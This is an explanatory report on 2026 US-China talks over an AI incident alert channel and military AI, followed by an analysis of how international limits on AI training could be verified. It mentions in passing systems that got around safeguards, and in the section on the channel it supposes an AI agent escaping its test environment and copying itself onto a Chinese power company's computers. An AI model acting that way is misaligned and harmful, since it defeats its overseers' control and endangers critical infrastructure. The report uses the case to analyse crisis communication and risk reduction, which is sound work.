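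The omission probably reflects the fact sheet's purpose more than the content of the talks. The White House wrote it for "American workers, farmers, and industry", and a promise to talk later gave those groups no new sales. The fact sheet also left out other subjects. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared the two governments' announcements and found that China had discussed tariffs at some length, while the American statements did not address them.

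### From May to September

Bessent's eight-week period ended around 10 July. That month Trump told reporters that the United States had to be the leading AI power, adding, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quoted the remark as an example of hostile rhetoric that made cooperation on extreme risks harder. Trump also dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

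Others were growing more worried about AI. The United Nations' scientific panel warned in June that AI might cause a catastrophe, and 21 national leaders called for mandatory testing in September, after capable systems had got around safeguards. Prominent figures in technology and politics demanded stricter rules for weeks before the Washington summit, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article.

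The American government had narrower concerns. Nikkei reported in early September that American officials intended to bring up AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. They also wanted AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

American and Chinese security specialists who meet in an unofficial dialogue described a more dangerous version of the same problem. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, they warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. The government under attack could then have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it. The specialists' work helps inform official discussions, so Bessent's staff may well have known of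 it.

Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks in May, before most of the summer's warnings, so the warnings cannot be why AI first came up between them. They probably did help turn a vague promise into a specific proposal. Xi's visit also set a deadline, and Bessent needed something on AI that both presidents could accept. A warning line suited Trump because it would not slow American companies down, and Xi could accept it without showing anyone a Chinese model.

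### New York, 20 September

Four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described this as a channel for communication, not anything like a treaty, and said the two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency".

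Greer said the discussion did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although Beijing had wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue.

The Chinese side was polite but did not answer the American proposal. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua's account listed AI alongside trade and investment but left out the proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again about AI but did not set a date, place or format. Lower-ranking officials continued talking on Monday, and by Friday night the summit results included the proposal.

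### Two texts from Washington

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September, and for most of that time it seemed likely to end without any result on AI. On the last afternoon, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet late that night. The next day the Chinese foreign ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

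| | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | The same |
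| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

Apart from the name, the two passages match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. In May, by contrast, readers had to combine a Chinese spokesperson's answer with some American remarks to learn that the presidents had agreed on anything.

"Next exchange" implies that there had already been one, most likely the talks in Manhattan.

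*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government used "AI" the next day, so either there was no such agreement or Beijing did not feel bound by it. The White House has changed the term on its own website, where the menu listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities in September and "Lead the World in SI" after the Shenzhen meeting.

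The choice between "SI" and "AI" could matter if the two governments ever wrote binding rules. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, but Trump uses it for AI in general. A lawyer could argue that a duty to report "SI incidents" covers only the most powerful systems, while a duty to report "AI incidents" would also cover a simple program that steers a drone. The difference was harmless in September because neither version imposed such a duty.

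After its eight numbered items, the Chinese ministry added that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The pledge is separate from the AI channel and does not mention AI. The memorandum may still be more useful than the AI channel if a military system malfunctions at sea or in the air, because officers on each side would need to reach each other directly.

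The presidents were less enthusiastic than their officials were in writing. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue could not "be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

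### Shenzhen, 19 November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the next meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. He repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The exchange on testing would be new, since neither government had mentioned it in the September results, and it would involve the models themselves rather than accidents involving them.

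Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump repeated his opposition to global rules for AI. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called this one of the trip's major achievements. He did not mention a comparable agreement on testing practices.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, and they do not mean the same thing:

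| Bessent's words | A drone that loses its radio link and picks its own target | An air campaign that a general starts and software then runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| SI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed, if one strike is not "major" | Forbidden |
| No major operation "launched without a human being involved" | Allowed, if one strike is not "major" | Allowed |

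The first version would be the most far-reaching limit on military AI any two great powers have accepted, and would ban weapons both countries are developing. The third would require little more than what armies already do, since generals do not expect software to start wars. Bessent probably meant one of the narrower versions, because he used "major" twice.

Bessent is also the only source Reuters gives for the agreement. Xi's remarks in Washington make it plausible that he would endorse the general idea, but they were about how the technology should develop and included no promise about military operations. In Lima in 2024, both governments included the sentence on nuclear launches in their own readouts. They would need to do the same with a wider pledge before anyone could hold either of them to it. On the night of Bessent's interview, American and Russian diplomats in Geneva were resisting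 a mandate to negotiate binding limits on autonomous weapons, so Washington was evidently not ready to turn the broadest version of the agreement he described into law.

### The declaration with Putin

Russian President Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and on 19 November the three leaders issued a joint declaration. They promised to work for reform of the United Nations, produce more refined oil and stop the International Criminal Court from abusing its jurisdiction. They repeated what Reagan and Gorbachev had declared in 1985, that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on keeping nuclear weapons from spreading. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

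Each government put its own country first in the declaration's title. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) calls Xi "State Chairman", a literal translation of his Chinese title, while Xinhua calls him "President". These differences are harmless, but they show that even a joint declaration can have more than one version.

The omission of AI is surprising in that the three presidents could have extended the Lima sentence on nuclear launches to Russia without giving up any weapon. They may not have thought of it, or Putin may have wanted something in return. If they hold the new nuclear-risk dialogue, it could include the talks on AI among nuclear powers that Russia had already favoured.

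### Chips outside the room

AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, and the best come from American designers, above all Nvidia. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred the sale of the most advanced chips, and the equipment to make them, to China in order to slow its military and AI development. Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to hold back its whole economy and brought them up at the Geneva talks of 2024.

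Trump has been more willing to adjust export controls on chips. After meeting Xi in South Korea in October 2025, he said they had discussed chips but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line. In December he announced that he had told Xi the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200, a less advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. As with ZTE in 2018, a security restriction had become something one president could relax in a message to another.

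At the 2026 summits American officials kept chips separate from the AI talks, at least formally. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended the meetings in Beijing and Washington, so the participants must have had chips in mind. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls on chips again, and the rule took effect on the day the presidents met. The restrictions also cover chips in data centres outside China. Until then, a Chinese company that was not allowed to import a chip could rent time on the same kind of chip in another country and train its model over the internet.

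Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, offering H200s gives Washington less bargaining power than it once hoped.

If the two sides negotiated chips and incident warnings together, Beijing could ask for better chips in return for responding to warnings, and American critics would accuse the president of trading away security. Keeping chips out of the talks helps avoid both problems, but China then has to value the warning channel for its own sake. Xi did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the new rule, which suggests that the separation can survive some strain. The evidence is weak, though, because this was only one meeting, and Xi was hosting it at a summit he wanted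 to succeed.

### The November session and the G20 in Miami

The dialogue's next exchange was due in or before November. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and the governments could count that conversation as the exchange. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session. Bessent afterwards described what the presidents had agreed, rather than a working meeting with delegations and an agenda.

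The incident channel also seems to have moved slowly. On 18 November, eight weeks after the Washington summit, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) still described setting it up as something the presidents might discuss that week. The 1963 hotline was working ten weeks after American and Soviet delegates signed the memorandum on it, but the two sides had already agreed on its route and equipment.

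Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up most of the time. The two governments still have to complete the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the future of their wider tariff truce also depends on the meeting. The Chinese text from September recorded only that the two presidents endorsed extending earlier trade arrangements. Announcing that the AI channel has opened would be convenient because it would not need agreement from the other G20 members. Trump has asked the group to leave AI alone, so he is unlikely to support anything broader there.

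### What the channel still needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its controlled environment and starts copying itself onto computers in a Chinese power company. For the channel to help, several people have to act quickly, one after another. The American company has to notice and tell the US government. A US official has to judge whether the case is serious enough to report, and someone with authority has to approve the message. A Chinese official has to be on duty to receive it and pass it to whoever defends the power grid. The Chinese government then has to believe the message and refrain from retaliating.

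The first gap is at the company, because American developers are private firms and the law does not require them to report as quickly as a crisis would demand. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in immediate danger. The security specialists quoted by Reuters were worried about decisions that governments would have to make within minutes.

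Staffing is the next problem. Neither government has named the offices at each end or promised to have someone there at night. Al-Sayed discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the round-the-clock link between Washington and Moscow, as a model for the AI channel. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, officers at those centres exchanged more than 25,000 routine notices about matters such as missile movements. The treaty specified when each notice was due, and standard formats set its contents. These exchanges kept the equipment and staff in daily use. No treaty requires routine messages on the AI channel, so its operators could go months without a message and then have to handle a very difficult one.

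The threshold for reporting is harder to settle. Bessent's "national security events" could include an escaped model, a terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the theft of a model's files or an accident with a military drone. Each government would like the other to report all of these but would prefer to report few of its own. Reporting an escape would reveal to a rival that a company has lost control of a system, and perhaps how, while reporting a theft would reveal that there is something worth stealing. A very low threshold would overwhelm the operators with trivial reports, but a high one would let each government decide that its own embarrassing incidents did not qualify. Berkowitz pointed out that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

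The governments have not agreed what should happen after a message arrives. The recipient might want the other country to shut the system down, supply technical details or let experts talk directly. The sender might want an assurance that the recipient will not retaliate while the facts are uncertain. If they leave these questions until the first incident, they will have to negotiate them during a crisis.

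A message's contents affect whether it is worth believing. Suppose Chinese officials find the agent in the power company's computers and think it equally likely that Washington sent it deliberately or that it escaped by accident. The Americans then call to say it was an accident. If they would say this in either case, the Chinese learn nothing from the call, and the chance of a deliberate attack is still 50 percent. Now suppose the message must include records from the company's own computers showing how the agent escaped. An honest sender can always supply them, but an attacker could forge convincing ones only one time in ten. Out of 100 cases, 50 would be accidents with genuine records and five would be attacks with convincing forgeries. If the Chinese receive convincing records, the chance of an attack therefore falls to 5 in 55, or about 9 percent.

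The two governments would gain a good deal by agreeing in advance on what evidence should come with a warning. But they would have to show each other some of the inner workings of their companies' systems, which each has tried to hide.

### Is a thin channel worth having?

In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Prescott (2026) thinks the Washington summit may be remembered as a "fatal blunder", when both governments and the AI industry "collectively chose ceremony over action". The summit texts support this criticism. After four months of preparation, the two presidents agreed only to exchange views and to create a line that was still undefined. They accepted no duty to test their models or to hold back a dangerous one. A modest success can also do harm if leaders treat the matter as settled.

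Opinion was divided, however, as the title of *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Officials who have met before know whom to call and can tell a routine complaint from a real emergency. The newsletter logogram likewise favours a lightweight but formal notification system because it is achievable.

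American experience with the Chinese military partly supports both sides. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take as a precedent the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get some practical or strategic value from them. These talks have lasted for decades, but China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. In February 2023, during that gap, the American military shot down a Chinese balloon, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

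Chinese leaders have treated communication partly as a favour that they can withdraw to show displeasure. The United States did something similar in 2014 when it suspended its commission with Russia. An AI channel would be most useful when relations are at their worst, which is also when one side is most likely to stop answering. Keeping operators on duty at all times would reduce this risk, because a government would have to order them not to answer.

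On balance, the channel seems worth building because it costs little, needs no verification, and does not prevent anyone from seeking stricter limits. It would be useful mostly for accidents, however, since a government behind a deliberate attack could use the channel to deny responsibility, as Russia did over its link with Washington in 2016.

### Why the Treasury leads

At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department. In 2026 the main American negotiator was the treasury secretary. The simplest explanation is that his channel with China was the one that worked, as Sarah Beran had observed before the Beijing summit, so the officials who were already meeting took on AI as well.

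The arrangement has corrected the mismatch between the delegations at Geneva. Bessent and He Lifeng are both senior economic officials who meet often and work on the same summits. He Lifeng is also a vice premier, so he ranks above the Chinese ministries that would have to cooperate, as Xi's envoy did in the 2015 talks on commercial hacking. He Lifeng has no authority over the Chinese armed forces, which answer to Xi through the Central Military Commission. Bessent does not command American forces either, although he announced an agreement on military operations.

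The Treasury has experience in stopping money from reaching terrorists, which is similar to Bessent's original idea of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, but it knows much less about the models. The government's AI testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules. Bessent had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over those rules, though he played down their differences after Shenzhen. He will need Lutnick's experts if the dialogue is to exchange methods for testing models, as he promised.

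The greater danger is that AI becomes one more item in a trade negotiation. The same four people discussed tariffs, rare earths and AI in Manhattan, and either side could hold up progress on one subject to get its way on another. China has broken off talks on hacking and on arms control before. Trade talks may be harder to abandon, since both economies would suffer. That gives the AI dialogue some protection while Bessent and He run both, but a successor on either side might not want to take on AI.

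## Whether limits on AI could be agreed and verified

The US-China incident channel does not require either government to limit any AI system. If an agreement did, each government would want proof that the other was complying, and would have to accept inspections in return. During the nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree even on how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of tremors that might have been underground tests. Data centres contain more secrets than most of those sites did, so inspections of them would probably be harder to agree on.

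### Enough inspection, but not too much

Arms races cost both sides money, yet governments seldom agree to limit them. Fear of cheating is only part of the reason, since a government can usually prove that it is complying by letting foreigners inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the trouble is that inspections can also expose military weaknesses. For example, inspectors who come to count missiles may also learn how to destroy them.

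A workable deal therefore has to meet two conditions. In simplified form, they are:

- Transparency: p ≥ G / (G + L)
- Security: E(p) ≤ V

Here p is the chance that monitoring catches a violation, G is what a government gains by cheating undetected, and L is what it loses if caught. A government has no incentive to cheat when the expected gain, (1 − p)G, is no larger than the expected loss, pL. The transparency condition is this inequality rearranged. E(p) is what the inspecting side could gain by breaking the deal and using what it has learned, and it grows with p because closer inspection reveals more. V is what that side gains by keeping the deal.

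In an example with invented numbers, a government would gain 30 points from a secret AI project but lose 20 if its rival found out. To deter the project, monitoring must catch at least 30/50, or 60 percent, of violations. If monitoring catches a share p of violations, the inspecting side could gain 25p points by exploiting what it learns, or 20 points by keeping the deal. It will therefore keep the deal as long as p is no higher than 20/25, or 80 percent. In this example, any system that catches between 60 and 80 percent of violations would work.

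If the same computers also run military software, the inspecting side could gain 40p. The upper limit then falls to 50 percent, and no level of inspection satisfies both governments. They might still reach a deal by using instruments that reveal less or by setting a heavier penalty. If L rose to 30, the minimum would fall to 50 percent, just low enough to meet the upper limit.

Iraq shows what can happen when the two conditions conflict. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. They therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Most Cold War agreements avoided the problem because each side could use its own satellites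 to check the other's compliance.

### Why AI is a difficult case

The conflict is worse when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, because inspectors have to look harder to tell them apart. It is also worse when armed forces and companies use the technology widely, because inspectors then see much that is unrelated to the agreement. Political scientists who compared 24 military technologies found that arms control had failed for almost every one with both problems, including drones and cyber weapons.

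Long-range missiles became easier to control once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked for inspections to tell them apart, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets still took off from large open pads, so satellites could distinguish them. Space technology, however, became harder to control. In the anti-satellite talks of the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle among the banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to prove it harmless.

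Civilian and military nuclear plants look alike, but they are separate from most other military and industrial work, so governments could let international inspectors in without exposing much else.

Military and civilian AI can be hard to tell apart. A program that plans deliveries may differ little from one that plans air strikes, and armies, banks and hospitals can all run AI on the same kinds of computer. One response is to restrict how governments use AI rather than limit the technology itself.

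Pessimism about verification is more justified for small programs than for the most capable models, whose developers need thousands of specialised chips in large buildings. If a limit covered all large training runs, civilian and military, inspectors would also not have to tell the two apart. But companies would have to give up products that have nothing to do with weapons, and inspectors would still work in buildings full of secrets.

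### Limits on uses

An agreement on uses would forbid particular tasks, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision, but would not restrict models or computers. Inspectors could read procedures, watch exercises and interview officers. But a government could change its software after the inspection, and allowing inspections would mean showing a rival how it commands its forces.

Some forbidden uses of AI can be detected without inspectors because their effects are visible. If two governments promised not to let AI systems attack each other's power grids, a blackout would show that something had gone wrong. But they would learn this only after the damage, and proving who was responsible would be as hard as it is with hacking.

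Inspectors could monitor what data centres are used for, for example by checking that chips run only approved models or by looking for work on biological weapons. This monitoring could expose what millions of ordinary customers ask AI systems to do.

### Limits on training

Developers train an AI model by running a very large number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. More FLOP generally produce a more capable model, so several draft treaties cap the number used in training. That number is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors could check it.

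Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify limits on AI training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of its data and code. Inspectors could then rerun short stretches of the training to check whether they led from one snapshot to the next. In the same year, Mauricio Baker compared AI verification with nuclear verification and concluded that the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed, but only with substantial preparation.

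Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods, and think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance by itself:

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | A rival may not trust the chip's maker; old chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
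| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work matches the total | Checking needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that do not match | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Anything that spies or intercepts pick up | Other countries cannot easily check it |

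A power meter can help verify limits on AI without revealing what the computers are calculating. If it shows that a data centre's chips did about 100 units of work, but the operator's declared jobs account for only 80, the operator has to explain the other 20.

A careful cheat would try to disguise forbidden training as permitted work, such as answering users' questions. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while researchers hid training inside work declared as answering users' questions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking.

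Governments could not yet rely on such devices. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

The inspected company would expose its models, data and code, which are very valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the evidence on small groups of computers that both sides have physically secured. In terms of the two conditions, such equipment would lower E(p) without lowering p. Much of the technical research on verification has this aim.

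### Chips and data centres

Inspectors can monitor training only in data centres they know about. Their task is easier because AI chips depend on a few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An agency with access to these suppliers could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site.

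Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Of the AI computing power added since 2022, 72 percent has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The US and Chinese governments could therefore bring most of this computing power under inspection. Monitoring only the best-known AI developers would not be enough, because they probably use less than half of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

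Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling may help explain why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world total at just over 5 percent, about half the newer figure.

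Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 has chillers like those of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100s. They cannot rule out that a government trying to hide a site could conceal 10,000 or even 100,000.

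How much a hidden site matters depends on the cap. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 achieves in training, a site would need this long to reach two possible caps:

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

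*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes capping training compute at 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which would require inspectors to find sites small enough to pass for ordinary offices. Two other proposals set the cap at 10²⁷, which would let inspectors concentrate on very large sites but would also permit far more powerful models. Similarly, a complete ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred bombs, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance of power much more under a ban.

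A fixed cap on computation would not limit AI's abilities for long. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ after about six years at the slow rate and less than two at the fast one. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, restrict research into better methods, or both.

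The inspected side would have to hand over a full list of its data centres, which the other side could use to choose targets in a war. Both governments may have AI chips at secret military sites and may well refuse to list them. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust.

### Model weights

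Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. The largest leading open models each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett explains that developers make many copies during ordinary training, so a government could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove that none remained, a problem nobody has solved.

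An inspector could check whether registered chips were running a forbidden model. But a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a few, and a cheat could easily hide those. The inspector would also need some information about the model's weights to recognise it. A digital fingerprint of the weights file would keep the weights secret, but a cheat could change a few numbers in the file to produce a different fingerprint.

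These difficulties favour imposing a limit before anyone trains the dangerous model, a moment that negotiators missed with multiple warheads.

### The case for a treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans AI training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²². Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. People could keep using existing models, but the coalition would restrict research into more capable ones.

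They base their argument on the size of the risk. Many experts think there is around a 10 percent chance that future AI will cause human extinction, and governments demand far lower risks from the nuclear industry. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so they think both countries have to stop. They admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, could leak secrets and might help authoritarian governments. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist.

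Barnett, who also works at MIRI, offers people who do not want a halt today a reason to prepare for one. Governments may want a halt later, and it will be harder to arrange as chips spread and small groups of computers become able to train powerful models. Nobody will know in advance which step makes control impossible. Barnett therefore recommends tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated now, while this costs relatively little.

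The treaty rests on the assumption, made in November 2025, that existing models were safe enough to leave in use, and this may not remain true. If a model can do AI research itself, its owner can make progress without a large training run, and inspectors would have to watch every computer able to run the model. Companies are already trying to automate that research. The treaty's restrictions on research would also require governments to keep track of scientists. The American consultants of 1946 considered this one of the chief defects of relying on inspectors to control atomic energy.

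### The case for small steps first

An incident channel, a list of large data centres or an exchange of testing methods would require much less of governments than limits on AI would. Each government could find out whether the other answers messages and keeps minor promises before risking anything important. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, so governments need not wait for relations to improve before starting.

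Small steps could also prepare for a larger agreement. Baker's 2023 report recommended building an incomplete verification system early, so that governments could close its gaps quickly if they decided to. They might decide suddenly; Baker and colleagues point to the rapid international cooperation that followed the September 2001 terrorist attacks and the Cuban missile crisis. Engineers who had already tested network taps in a few willing data centres could offer leaders a usable tool after a serious AI accident.

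The danger is that governments take a first step and then stop. Officials can exchange views for years without limiting anything, as diplomats did over autonomous weapons, while chips spread and models improve. The two camps disagree mainly about how much time is left, and so about how fast to move. Scher and colleagues would also introduce their treaty in stages, and both camps want governments to share information and invest in verification.

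### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states can restrain each other without a treaty, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. If one state came close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then attack the data centre's power supply with malicious software and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre itself. Expecting this, no state would try to race ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

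The scheme relies on the threat of sabotage, so it does not depend on trust, foreign inspectors or a Senate vote. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, and the major powers already have skilled hackers. A treaty might need a similar threat behind it. Scher and colleagues would allow their coalition to disrupt forbidden projects, and Barnett accepts that this could mean military force in extreme cases.

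Critics doubt that the nuclear analogy holds. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that nobody could miss. Under this scheme, a government would have to strike first, against a project whose progress it could only estimate, with no agreed sign that the project had gone too far. The attack could start a war between nuclear powers, so a rival might reasonably doubt that anyone would carry it out. Developers could also spread their work over many sites or move it underground. If they had already finished training the model, a copy of its weights could survive the destruction of the building.

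Sabotage also requires much of the information that inspectors would need. The attacker has to find the data centre and work out what it is doing, usually without the owner's help. A government that bombs the wrong building cannot undo the mistake, whereas an inspector who suspects the wrong one can ask to see more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would reduce these dangers by having states clarify what would provoke an attack, put data centres far from cities and accept some inspection, which makes their scheme begin to resemble arms control.

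### The fear of losing the lead

Some Americans oppose any limit because they expect China to break it. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg makes the broader argument, about nuclear weapons, that Russia and China want to overturn the existing order and so do not share the American interest in stability on which an agreement would depend.

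The United States could instead try to stay ahead by denying China chips. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Even *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that an agreement may be unnecessary if export controls and very strong security preserve the American lead. Washington could then regulate its own companies with less worry about being overtaken.

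However, a lead in chips does not guarantee much of a lead in models. Since 2022, China has added about a seventh as much computing power as the United States, yet Scher and colleagues estimate that the closest Chinese company is only about six months behind. Spies could narrow the gap further by stealing model weights. An American lead also would not protect anyone from an accident in an American laboratory.

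Beijing has its own reason to distrust a freeze on AI now, because it would preserve American superiority, as a freeze on missiles would have done in 1967. But a cap on the largest training runs would restrain the United States most, since it leads, so Washington might be harder to persuade than Beijing.

### Arms control after New START

Nuclear arms control, where Washington and Moscow had the most practice, no longer offers an encouraging example. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, though it said it would stay within the limits.

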